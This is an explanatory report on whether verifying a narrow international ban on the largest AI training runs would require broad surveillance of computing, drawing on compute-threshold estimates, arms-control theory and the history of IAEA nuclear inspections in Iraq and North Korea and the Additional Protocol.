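# Does verifying a narrow ban on AI training require broad surveillance of computing?

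## What a narrow training ban forbids and what checking it involves

A narrow training ban is an agreement between states that forbids only the largest computations used to create AI models. No such treaty exists, but researchers have proposed several versions, mostly because they worry that the largest computations will produce systems nobody can control. The text of such a ban can be short, but checking compliance may be a much larger task, because a state that wants to know whether a rival is running a forbidden computation may have to inspect a great many computers running permitted ones. Researchers disagree about how much inspection this would take. The answer matters to governments with military secrets, and to companies, universities and individuals who would be inspected without doing anything the treaty forbids.

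### Training runs, thresholds and chips

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training is the computation that sets them. In a training run, a computer repeatedly feeds data through the model, measures how far the output is from what it should be, and adjusts the parameters slightly. Inference means running the finished model to get answers, as when someone asks a chatbot a question.

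Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A training threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for models that may pose "systemic risks", though it puts duties on their makers rather than banning the models.

How narrow a ban is depends on its compute threshold. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that counts AI models and chips, lists only one model above 10^26 FLOP by February 2025, xAI's Grok-3, but at least 324 above 10^23. A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. These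 forecasts assume no ban, but they give a rough idea of how many projects a ban would affect.

The same AI chips, processors that do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel, can both train a model and run it to answer users' questions, which is called inference. Analysts count these chips in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at low (8-bit) precision. In 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its computing roughly evenly between inference and research and training combined, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It owns very little of the hardware and rents most of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. An inspector at one of these companies' data centres would therefore find permitted and possibly forbidden work on the same kind of machine, in a building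 that neither the developer nor the state owns.

A threshold limits chips multiplied by time, so a small site running for a long period can, at least on paper, match a huge one running for a few days. If chips run at a third of their peak speed, 5,000 H100-equivalents perform about 10^26 operations in a year. Meta's Prometheus site, the largest AI data centre at the end of May 2026, had about 760,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate and could do the same in two and a half days.

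### The width of a ban and the width of its verification

Verification means gathering evidence that a party is keeping an agreement, while punishing a breach is enforcement. A narrow ban can require broad verification, and the reverse is also possible.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) compares two possible nuclear bans. The first forbids producing the uranium or plutonium for bombs. Inspectors would go to reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants, which are large, few and slow. The second forbids only the last step, turning the material into a weapon. This ban is narrower, but inspectors might have to visit many military bases, because the work is small in scale, quick and easy to pass off as testing ordinary explosives. A footnote extends the point to the 1920s and 1930s, when states could not agree to limit military vehicles, partly because civilian ones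 were so similar. A ban on all motor vehicles would have been far easier to check, but the economy would have had to do without them.

An inspector who receives a state's declaration has to check whether it is true and whether it leaves anything out. Nuclear inspectors call these correctness and completeness. To check correctness, they can go to the declared site, count what is there and compare it with the records. Completeness is harder to check, because to show that no undeclared training run took place, inspectors have to account for every place where one could have.

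Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, divide the problem for AI in a similar way. Inspectors first locate the AI chips, then rule out the facilities that could not support a large training run, and then check that the remaining ones are not running one. For the last step they describe "compute accounting", in which the data centre keeps a register of the jobs its chips have done, inspectors verify that the register is accurate, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

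This argument works by subtraction, so it fails if the total is wrong. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, accounting perfectly for every known chip does little good if 5,000 more are running elsewhere. By the end of 2025, AI chip makers had sold about 20.2 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI could place 5.2 million of them, or 26 percent, in the large data centres it tracks. The other 15 million would fill 3,000 sites of 5,000 each. That number of sites is hypothetical, and some of those chips are surely in large sites that Epoch has not catalogued, but it shows how verifying a ban on a handful of training runs could involve inspecting thousands of sites.

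Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings, since few companies make the chips. Inspectors would then have a record of every buyer of AI chips. Most of the users they checked would have no part in the forbidden activity. Epoch AI's middle estimates for five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence group and SpaceXAI) total about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, or about 30 percent of all AI computing capacity sold.

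### Four ways in which verification can be broad

People who object to "broad surveillance" of computing may have quite different burdens in mind, and a verification scheme can impose a lot of one burden but little of the others.

One burden is reporting, which grows with the number of people and firms that must send in declarations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a light version. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company would check the notification before giving access to its computers. At first, only large training runs would require notification. A chip register, which lists AI chips with their location and owner, is much wider because it includes owners who don't train models.

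Depth is how much an inspector learns at a site. An inspector who counts chips and installs cameras to check that none leave learns roughly how big the facility is, while one who reads the code learns how the company makes its products.

Verification can also be broad in reach, allowing inspectors to search places the state never declared. Coe and Vaynman note that Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1990s Iraq were numerous and large enough to hide serious weapons work, so inspectors had to be able to look inside them. But he also lived in them, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown.

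Finally, a regime can watch individuals. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for many kinds of claim. A voluntary reporting channel for employees is a mild form of this, but compulsory interviews, or a list of researchers whose work a state must follow, would be much more intrusive.

Negotiators can trade some of these burdens for others. Chips that report their own approximate location would spare data centres a visit and disclose little, but every relevant chip would need a tamper-proof version of the mechanism. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for such technology where it is not ready. That substitution increases the depth of inspection.

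### Why states seldom accept enough monitoring

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control agreements are rare because inspections can reveal more than compliance. An inspection that shows a base has no banned weapons may also show how to attack it. Without this risk, they would expect agreements to be common, because arms races are expensive and a state can prove its restraint by allowing inspections.

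Their model has one state that may arm in secret and another that monitors it. Each attempt to cheat costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ* in a given period. If it has not yet succeeded, the monitor detects it with probability *τ*. Let *S* be the surplus that a deal creates by avoiding the costs of arming and conflict, *G* the gain to the cheater from becoming armed compared with being back in a world without the deal, and *δ* a discount for the future. The cheater stays honest if

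*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

The right side of the inequality is the temptation to cheat, and the left side is the most the cheater can lose, weighted by the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because the monitor detects it or because the new weapon becomes public. The inequality sets a minimum for *τ*, and so for how good monitoring must be. If a state's own satellites and spies meet that minimum, inspectors are unnecessary. If they don't, inspectors can raise *τ*, but their visits may also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war, and beyond a certain level of openness that state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. This sets a maximum for *τ*. A deal with inspectors is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. The model implies that if inspections disclosed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible,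 however strong the temptation.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of land-based missiles, is evidence that the design of inspections can affect whether countries accept them. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them on its own soil. A later proposal gave inspectors access to a single production facility, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the others. Engineers working on confidential checks for data centres are likewise trying to detect violations without exposing confidential information.

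The model has two limitations when applied to AI. It treats the running costs of inspection as negligible, which is reasonable for one missile factory but less obviously so for thousands of computing sites. It also includes harm from openness only when that harm weakens a state's position in a conflict. It therefore leaves out a company's loss of a trade secret, or the burden on a researcher who has to explain her work to an inspector, unless the state is weaker as a result.

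Coe and Vaynman add that a capability requires more intrusive inspection if it is small, quick to produce, possible at many sites, or similar to civilian equipment. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) develop a theory of the last factor, based on how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and how deeply the technology is integrated into armed forces and the economy. Inspectors must look more closely as the uses become harder to tell apart, and they learn more information outside the scope of the inspection as integration deepens. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapons technologies by these two measures and found a different pattern in each combination.

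| | Few, specialised uses | Many uses throughout army and economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft: states rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections, which states could accept | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

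Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner a "dead zone". Nuclear technology stays out of it because an inspector at a power reactor learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. A technology's position can also change over time. In 1964 a proposed freeze on missiles failed in large part because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles shared boosters and launch facilities, and the Americans wanted to inspect both. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, the space rockets had grown larger, and the United States stopped asking for inspections.

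### Two positions on AI

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to control it to meet "insurmountable challenges". Many critics of comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons make similar arguments. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports their objections that AI is a general-purpose technology and that it is digital and hard to detect. On this view, verifying even a narrow ban would require broad monitoring, perhaps too broad for states to accept.

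The more specific argument for broad monitoring is that a cheat would train models differently from today's developers, who put their largest runs into a few big data centres because nothing stops them. Scher and Thiergart point out that a state breaking a ban would probably spread the work over many smaller groups of chips, say 5,000 in each, so "it may be necessary to monitor even relatively small data centers". A developer could also rent computers in a country outside the agreement, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions as a way round location checks. And as methods improve, a given number of operations yields a more capable model, which would put pressure on the parties to lower the threshold.

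Others think that checking a few large sites is enough, at least for the projects that matter most. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. But they hold that a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks, would be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI development and would not be part of the economy until it succeeded. Such a project belongs in the top left-hand corner of the table. A state could protect its other secrets by keeping the computers that serve its armed forces away from the training sites. Inspectors would have to judge the size of a training run rather than tell military from civilian AI, the distinction that concerned Vaynman and Volpe, because a training ban applies to any sufficiently large run, whoever the customer is.

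The facts about AI chips and data centres lend this position some support. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. The big sites are also not easy to hide. The 99 data centres in one Epoch AI survey have a combined power capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, almost twice New York City's peak demand.

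However, these figures come from a market in which nobody has a reason to hide computing power. If five companies own 71 percent of it, others own nearly six million H100-equivalents. But splitting a training run among distant sites takes more than dividing the work, because the sites must keep exchanging data. Epoch AI noted in mid-2026 that clusters joining several campuses were still uncommon, and that developers had demonstrated them only below the largest scale.

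Much of the disagreement is about how the smallest training run the treaty forbids compares with the amount of computing inspectors can safely leave unmonitored. At a threshold of 10^28 FLOP, a violator would need about half a million H100-equivalents for a year, and monitoring large sites might well be enough if the run could not be split across many small ones. One draft treaty would set the threshold at 10^24 FLOP. Fifty of those chips could cross that in a year, so inspectors could not rule out a violation from a list of large data centres.

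## How nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's weapons programme

Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme throughout the 1980s. During that time, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre twice a year to audit the nuclear material it had declared. They did not detect the programme, although some of it was in buildings next to the ones they entered. The case is directly relevant to any AI treaty whose inspectors would visit only declared data centres.

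### An audit of declared material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA checks, known as safeguards, on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Each of these states signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement based on a 1972 IAEA model, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required*, known as INFCIRC/153. The model's negotiators focused on material because they thought getting plutonium or enriched uranium was the hardest step towards a bomb, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history written for the US government.

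The checks work like a financial audit. The state divides its plants into areas, measures the material entering and leaving each one, and periodically counts what is there. For each area, the material unaccounted for is

*M* = (*B* + *I* − *D*) − *E*,

where *B* is the stock at the start of the period, *I* the increases, *D* the decreases and *E* the stock that the count finds at the end. No measurement is exact, so *M* is seldom zero, and the IAEA has to judge whether it is too large to be measurement error. Inspectors compare the books with their own measurements, and they use seals and cameras to learn whether anyone has moved material between visits. The compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart propose for data centres would do much the same with chip-hours.

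The IAEA wanted to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, before a state could make a weapon from it. It set this quantity at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share.

During routine inspections, inspectors could go only to a plant's "strategic points", places agreed in advance where they could measure the flow of material. They normally gave a day to a week's notice, although the rules also allowed some unannounced visits. A reactor could receive at most one-sixth of a person-year of routine inspection each year. The IAEA could ask only for the minimum information it needed, and if a state considered a design especially sensitive, inspectors had to read it on the state's premises.

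States with nuclear industries wanted these limits. They feared that foreign inspectors would pass technical secrets to competitors, and they complained that the treaty did not require inspections in the five recognised nuclear powers, whose companies competed with theirs. In 1967 the United States and Britain tried to answer this complaint by offering to open their civilian plants to the IAEA. Western European governments also wanted to leave inspections to Euratom, their own agency, but the Soviet Union, which was anxious about West Germany's nuclear potential, blocked this (Fischer 2007, *Nuclear Safeguards*).

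### Legal coverage and actual practice

The opening paragraphs of INFCIRC/153 give the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, which is far more than inspectors could routinely see. But inspectors spent nearly all their effort checking whether states' declarations were correct and very little checking whether they were complete. Pierre Goldschmidt, then head of safeguards, wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1999) that the traditional system had "tacitly assumed" that declarations were complete.

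The model did allow access beyond the strategic points, through special inspections. The IAEA could seek access to further places or records if a state's information was "not adequate" for the agency's task, but it first had to consult the state and get its agreement. If the state refused, the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member governments, could call the access "essential and urgent" and eventually report the state to the UN Security Council. People came to see special inspections as confrontational and as requiring compelling evidence. Before 1993 the IAEA had carried out only one, in Romania, where the new government had asked it to investigate the previous government's activities.

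Lawyers still dispute whether a comprehensive safeguards agreement alone lets the IAEA investigate undeclared material. Laura Rockwood, formerly the IAEA's head safeguards lawyer, reads the agency's authority broadly. *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (Arms Control Law, 2014) objects that the history she cites contains little about what any government except the American one thought when negotiating the model.

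### What inspectors found in 1991

In April 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to declare its nuclear weapons work and gave the IAEA much wider search powers than any safeguards agreement did. Iraq at first denied having any material usable in weapons.

Iraq's declared nuclear facilities were at Al Tuwaitha, a research centre outside Baghdad. They included two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, and took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) by Thorne, who led one of the inspection teams. In other buildings, Iraqi scientists had converted uranium into the forms needed for enrichment, tested enrichment equipment and separated plutonium. They had also irradiated undeclared uranium in a safeguarded reactor and recovered about five grams of plutonium, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear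 Weapons*, FAS's digest of IAEA reports. When inspectors knew of only three grams, Iraq called the quantity insignificant. Germany's representative answered that the IAEA might have exempted so little from safeguards if Iraq had reported it, according to the minutes in the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991).

The larger plants were elsewhere. At Al Tarmiya, Iraq enriched uranium by electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned. An EMIS machine sends a beam of electrically charged uranium through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply, so collectors can catch it separately. Iraq was building a duplicate plant at Ash Sharqat. Al Jesira, in the north, made the uranium compounds for the machines, Al Furat was to produce centrifuges for another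 method of enrichment, and Al Atheer was to develop and build the weapons. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program*, put the value of the programme at $5–10 billion and its staff at about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

The inspectors had missed an enormous industrial effort, but it had not yet produced enough enriched uranium for a bomb. Eight large separators were in limited operation at Tarmiya when the war began, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*. Iraq declared that it had produced 640 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 7.2 percent at Tuwaitha and 685 grams at 3 percent at Tarmiya. Together these contained about 67 grams of uranium-235, less than 0.3 percent of a significant quantity.

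Foreign intelligence guided much of the search. The first team, in May 1991, found bombed buildings that the Iraqis had stripped of equipment. At Tarmiya, supposedly a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed a power supply that did not fit that purpose, but they could not explain it. After they left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha, and veterans of the American wartime nuclear programme studied the team's pictures of Tarmiya. The discs were magnets for electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), a method of enriching uranium. When guards kept the second team outside a military camp, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment.

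Iraq admitted to an enrichment programme on 7 July. In September another tip led inspectors to two buildings in Baghdad, where they found a progress report on weapon design. The inspectors refused to give up the documents, so the Iraqi authorities detained them in the car park for several days.

### Missing powers and unused powers

Much of the hidden work was beyond the inspectors' legal reach. Routine inspections were limited to agreed "strategic points", and most of Tuwaitha lay outside them. Most safeguards procedures did not apply to uranium concentrate until it had been refined to a form suitable for fuel or enrichment, so Iraq could produce more than 100 tonnes at Al Qaim for use at Al Jesira without reporting it. Iraq also did not have to declare the workshops that made magnets and centrifuge parts, because they held no nuclear material. Foreign suppliers had no duty to tell the IAEA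 about the specialised equipment they sold to Iraq.

Sources disagree about how much uranium Iraq failed to report. Thorne puts the amount at nearly 400 tonnes, including some imported from Niger and Portugal, but Rosenthal and colleagues write that Iraq had properly declared its uranium concentrate from those two countries. In either case, Iraq broke its agreement by concealing refined and enriched uranium.

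The IAEA also failed to make full use of the powers it had. It could re-examine the design of declared plants at any time but rarely did, and it did not systematically study public information about a state's nuclear work. The standard terms let a state withhold a new plant's design until 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant, so Iraq could nearly finish Ash Sharqat without telling the IAEA. INFCIRC/153 left this deadline to supplementary arrangements, so the Board was able to bring it forward in 1992 without a new agreement.

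The IAEA also never asked for a special inspection in Iraq, though it is unclear what it could have based one on. At least one government had suspected Tarmiya before the war. Governments were also intercepting Iraq's purchases for its centrifuge programme in 1990, but gave the IAEA no evidence that would have led it to a site. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that a tip about Tarmiya would have been enough for a special inspection without much stronger evidence. The IAEA therefore left this power unused partly because it lacked information, which a right of access alone would not have supplied.

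At the IAEA Board's meeting in September 1991, Canada's representative argued that INFCIRC/153 was not to blame, because Iraq had deliberately circumvented it. That is a weak defence of a system meant to deter deliberate cheating. His warning that the inspectors owed their success to Iraq's military defeat, and might not have such authority the next time, was more persuasive. The reforms came only after the discoveries in Iraq. States had discussed stronger safeguards at an NPT conference in 1990 but had not formally adopted the recommendations, according to Mayhew in *Proactive or Reactive*.

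### North Korea, 1992–1993

The IAEA soon had reason to use its neglected powers in North Korea, which, unlike Iraq, had not just lost a war. North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. It declared a nearly finished plant at Yongbyon for reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. It said it had reprocessed fuel there only once, in 1990, and had obtained less than 100 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods.

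Inspectors in North Korea took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces inside the plant. The mix of isotopes in both products depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same batch should correspond, but these did not. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, compared them to "two gloves which don't match" in a briefing to the Security Council published by the IAEA (1993). The mismatch meant that there had to be other plutonium and other waste. The samples suggested several rounds of reprocessing, but they could not show whether North Korea had hidden grams or kilograms of plutonium.

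A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. American satellite photographs suggested two places where North Korea might have stored this waste. North Korean officials had already taken inspectors to one, which they described as a one-storey military building, but photographs taken during its construction showed a lower floor that landscaping now concealed. Workers had covered the other site with earth and planted trees there.

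On 9 February 1993 the IAEA formally requested a special inspection of both places, the first time it had demanded one at an undeclared site. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the IAEA had relied on another country's information. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency replied that it had no interest in non-nuclear military work and would discuss ways to protect secrets, but that a state could not exempt a site merely by calling it military.

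The IAEA's Board declared access to the two sites essential and urgent. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the NPT, and on 1 April the Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the matter to the Security Council. The Council could not compel North Korea to admit the inspectors. North Korea later negotiated with the United States and agreed to freeze its Yongbyon plants under IAEA supervision. The request for a special inspection had made North Korea's refusal public, but the IAEA still had no samples from the two sites.

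### Can an audit rule out a hidden programme?

More frequent visits to the strategic points, or better instruments there, would not have exposed Iraq's enrichment programme. The uranium from Al Qaim passed through plants that inspectors never visited, so the accounts at Tuwaitha would have balanced whether or not Tarmiya existed. Compute accounting has the same weakness if some chips are unregistered.

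The audits still had some value. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq planned to quickly make one or two bombs from its safeguarded highly enriched uranium, according to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998). Material accounting is meant to detect that kind of diversion, but inspectors visited only twice a year and might have found it too late. Rosenthal and colleagues report no significant diversion of declared material under any NPT agreement. Safeguards probably also helped push Iraq into building a separate and very expensive supply chain.

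North Korea shows that an audit can sometimes reveal undeclared work, but the hidden plutonium there had gone through a declared plant and left traces in it. The inspectors also had more freedom than in a routine inspection. They were checking North Korea's first declaration, and until the two sides had agreed on strategic points, INFCIRC/153 let them visit any location where the declaration or their own inspections indicated nuclear material. Samples from the declared plant might not have revealed work at a separate, distant one. A hidden training run would leave no such traces in somebody else's data centre, so inspectors would depend more on tracking chips from the factory.

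Wider access makes a large programme harder to hide. South Africa, which had dismantled its nuclear weapons, let inspectors go wherever they considered necessary. The inspectors asked about a disused test shaft, an abandoned facility and discrepancies in the material accounts, and their questions contributed to the government's decision in 1993 to disclose that it had built six bombs.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors missed whole factories in Iraq. After the war, they made unannounced visits to new locations, interviewed staff, and sampled air, water and vegetation. According to FAS, the IAEA had found no sign by 1998 that Iraq could still make a meaningful amount of weapon material, though it thought Iraq might have kept documents, specimens of important components and possibly some unenriched uranium. The IAEA cautioned that some uncertainty was inevitable in any countrywide search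 for things that are easy to conceal.

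## What the Additional Protocol added to nuclear inspections

After the discoveries in Iraq and North Korea, IAEA member states argued for several years about how much more inspectors should see. They settled on the Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA's Board approved the model text, INFCIRC/540, in May 1997. The protocol is a useful precedent for a training ban because it expanded verification without banning anything new. States without nuclear weapons had already promised not to acquire them, but governments that adopted the protocol now also had to report on mining companies, engineering firms and laboratories that had broken no rule.

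### Programme 93+2

In January 1992, IAEA officials proposed that states report their production, imports and exports of nuclear material and sensitive equipment, and that inspectors check the reports. Governments objected to the cost and doubted that the checks would work. Hans Blix asked the Board what its members would accept in exchange for confidence that countries were keeping their promises. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the Board adopted a voluntary scheme a year later. It covered trade in nuclear material and exports of specialised equipment, but left out production and routine checks.

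In April 1993 an expert group that advises the IAEA recommended environmental sampling, more use of public information and new arrangements for investigating suspect sites. Germany worried that the IAEA would look like an "international police force". That November the IAEA started a programme to work out what the recommendations would cost, whether they were legal and whether the techniques worked. It had two years to do this, so people called it Programme 93+2.

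The programme's staff separated the measures the IAEA could already take from those that needed new consent. Under existing agreements, inspectors could visit strategic points unannounced and collect environmental samples wherever they already had access. The IAEA could also install instruments that send data to its headquarters, study satellite images and ask for old operating records. In June 1995 the Board urged states to cooperate with these measures, and by late 1999 most were routine, according to the IAEA Bulletin.

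The IAEA needed new consent to collect information about mines, equipment makers and research that didn't involve nuclear material, and to enter many buildings away from the strategic points. The Board considered whether it could reinterpret the existing agreements instead. IAEA officials advised caution, because each agreement was a contract with a particular state and the IAEA could not interpret it alone. They also didn't want to rely on voluntary cooperation, which a state could withdraw. But asking for explicit consent had a drawback. Arms Control Law quotes a later volume of the same American history, which concludes that the protocol's existence suggests, politically if not legally, that the IAEA lacks these powers in states that haven't accepted it.

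The IAEA's proposals narrowed as governments examined them. In February 1995 the agency wanted information on commercial, industrial and military premises near nuclear sites, and its list of research locations included universities. Three months later it had dropped both. Its staff had also hoped to track dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and ordinary uses, to detect early signs of weapons work. The United States supported the idea, but the final lists contain no dual-use items. A committee open to all member states negotiated the text between July 1996 and April 1997. It could work quickly because the IAEA had supplied a relatively complete draft, according to *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010).

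### What states report and where inspectors may go

Kerr and Nikitin's 2017 memorandum for the US Congress, *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, sets out the protocol's requirements. Most of them correspond to something inspectors had missed in Iraq.

| What the protocol added | The gap it closed | Lawful activity it exposed |
|---|---|---|
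| Reports on uranium mines and mills, and access to them | Iraq could produce uranium concentrate without reporting it | Mining and ore processing |
| Reports on every building at a nuclear site, and access to them | Inspectors at Al Tuwaitha did not visit the buildings next door | Offices, stores and workshops on the site |
| Reports on fuel-cycle research without nuclear material | Engineers can develop enrichment machines before they need uranium | Laboratory research, some of it private |
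| Reports on makers of specialised nuclear equipment | Iraq's magnet and centrifuge workshops held no nuclear material | Engineering companies |
| Reports on exports of specialised equipment | Suppliers had no duty to tell the IAEA what they sold to Iraq | Trade in equipment for reactors and fuel plants |
| Environmental samples in more places | Inspectors could take samples only where they already had access | Whatever takes place at a location the IAEA names |

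Engineers developing a centrifuge make the rotors and test them mechanically before introducing uranium, so an agency that tracks only uranium learns of the project late. Under the protocol, a state must report the location and general nature of such research if the government controls it, and make "every reasonable effort" to report private research. It must also describe its approved plans for the nuclear industry over the next ten years. During the talks, Japan wanted to exempt safety research, and Egypt wanted to limit access to non-nuclear research.

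Equipment makers were harder to deal with. In 1995 Brazil's representative told the Board that one Brazilian installation bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, which also worked in many other industries. The representative argued that if inspectors could visit every place in a state's declaration, they could inspect all those companies, and no country would accept that. IAEA officials replied that they did not expect to ask for access to manufacturers' premises.

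The final text limits the burden by keeping the list of equipment short. About half of the listed manufacturing activities concern enrichment, and most of the others concern reprocessing, reactors and fuel. A firm that makes ordinary pumps has nothing to report. If a firm makes centrifuge parts, the state describes only the scale of the firm's operations. Inspectors can still ask to visit the firm if they need to resolve a question about the state's declaration.

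Export reports have a different advantage because they come from another country. A state that hides a plant can falsify its own declaration, but it has less control over what its suppliers report. The IAEA originally wanted routine import reports too, so that it could match each sale with a purchase, but it had to give this up.

Visits under the protocol are called complementary access. Inspectors can go to any place on a nuclear site to check that nobody is doing undeclared work there. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site for an inspection. To visit laboratories and factories without nuclear material, they need a question or an inconsistency to resolve. They can also ask to take environmental samples at a specific location anywhere in the country. Neither a safeguards agreement nor the protocol exempts a site just because it is military.

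An inspector typically takes an environmental sample by wiping a surface with a cloth, which a laboratory then checks for tiny amounts of nuclear material. The IAEA tested the method in 12 countries during Programme 93+2 and concluded that it could be powerful at or near a nuclear site. Officials had reached no conclusion about sampling over long distances, and Britain doubted it would work. The protocol therefore allows sampling over a wide area only after the Board approves the technique and the procedures.

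Managed access lets the host state limit what inspectors see during these visits. For example, the state can cover equipment or keep inspectors away from a commercial secret, as long as they can still get the assurance they need. The IAEA's advisers had recommended borrowing the idea from the then-new Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Limits on the new powers

States could still mine uranium and build centrifuges under the protocol. But a state that deliberately leaves a lawful centrifuge workshop out of its declaration now breaches the protocol, even if the workshop has no connection with weapons. Wider reporting requirements create more ways to break the rules, including by accident.

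Inspectors do not necessarily make regular visits to the places a state declares. The IAEA's governing bodies have said that it should apply the protocol in a way that is "neither mechanistic nor systematic", according to a 2002 IAEA booklet. If a state cannot give access to a place, it may be able to satisfy the inspectors by other means. Earlier drafts of the protocol also made some visits subject to a country's constitutional rules on property and searches, since many of the premises were private.

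States with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the detailed requirements of their safeguards agreements. By June 2025, 99 states had one in operation, more than half of all states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. The original version also suspended the duty to submit an initial report on nuclear material and the IAEA's right to carry out inspections. The IAEA's Board revised the standard text in 2005 to restore both, but 13 of the 99 states still used the original. The IAEA said in *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) that it could no longer draw any conclusion about those 13. States with little nuclear material can therefore have lighter safeguards, but the IAEA still needs enough information to confirm that they qualify.

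### Did routine inspections fall?

Supporters of wider reporting hoped it would let the IAEA make fewer routine visits. For example, a state must reprocess used reactor fuel before it can use the plutonium in a bomb. If inspectors are confident that a country has no secret reprocessing plant, they can check its used fuel less often. The IAEA's advisers proposed this exchange of wider reporting for fewer visits in 1993.

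The IAEA must reach a "broader conclusion" about a state before it can relax its checks in this way. This means it has found no sign that declared nuclear material has left peaceful use, and no sign of undeclared material or activities. It reached this conclusion for nine states for 2001. In the report for 2025, the number was 75, and evaluation continued for another 63 states with both agreements in force, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). A state can lose the conclusion through no fault of its own. The IAEA could not draw it for Ukraine because the war prevented inspectors from verifying some declared material.

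Of the 75 states with a broader conclusion for 2024, 71 were under "integrated safeguards", in which the IAEA combines the old and new measures to use its resources efficiently, according to a Japanese summary by JAEA. By June 2025 the IAEA had written or updated inspection plans for 45 such states under a revised procedure. Under this procedure, the expected number of annual field activities stayed the same or fell for almost all states and rose to a limited extent for a few.

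These figures suggest that wider powers need not lead to more visits, but they are weak evidence of a large reduction. They compare one planning method with the next, rather than the years before and after a state joined the protocol. The IAEA also had to keep the revised plans within its existing resources, so it could add few visits even where more might have been useful.

### Planning inspections for a whole country

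Under its older method, the IAEA decided how often to inspect a plant largely from its type. It now starts by asking how a country could obtain material for a bomb. Analysts list the possible routes, such as diverting declared fuel or building a secret enrichment plant, and estimate how long each would take. They classify a route as near term if it would take up to two years, medium term if two to five, and long term if more than five. Shorter routes and those involving more sensitive material get more attention. The analysts then choose how often to inspect each plant, where to seek complementary access and what to look for in public information.

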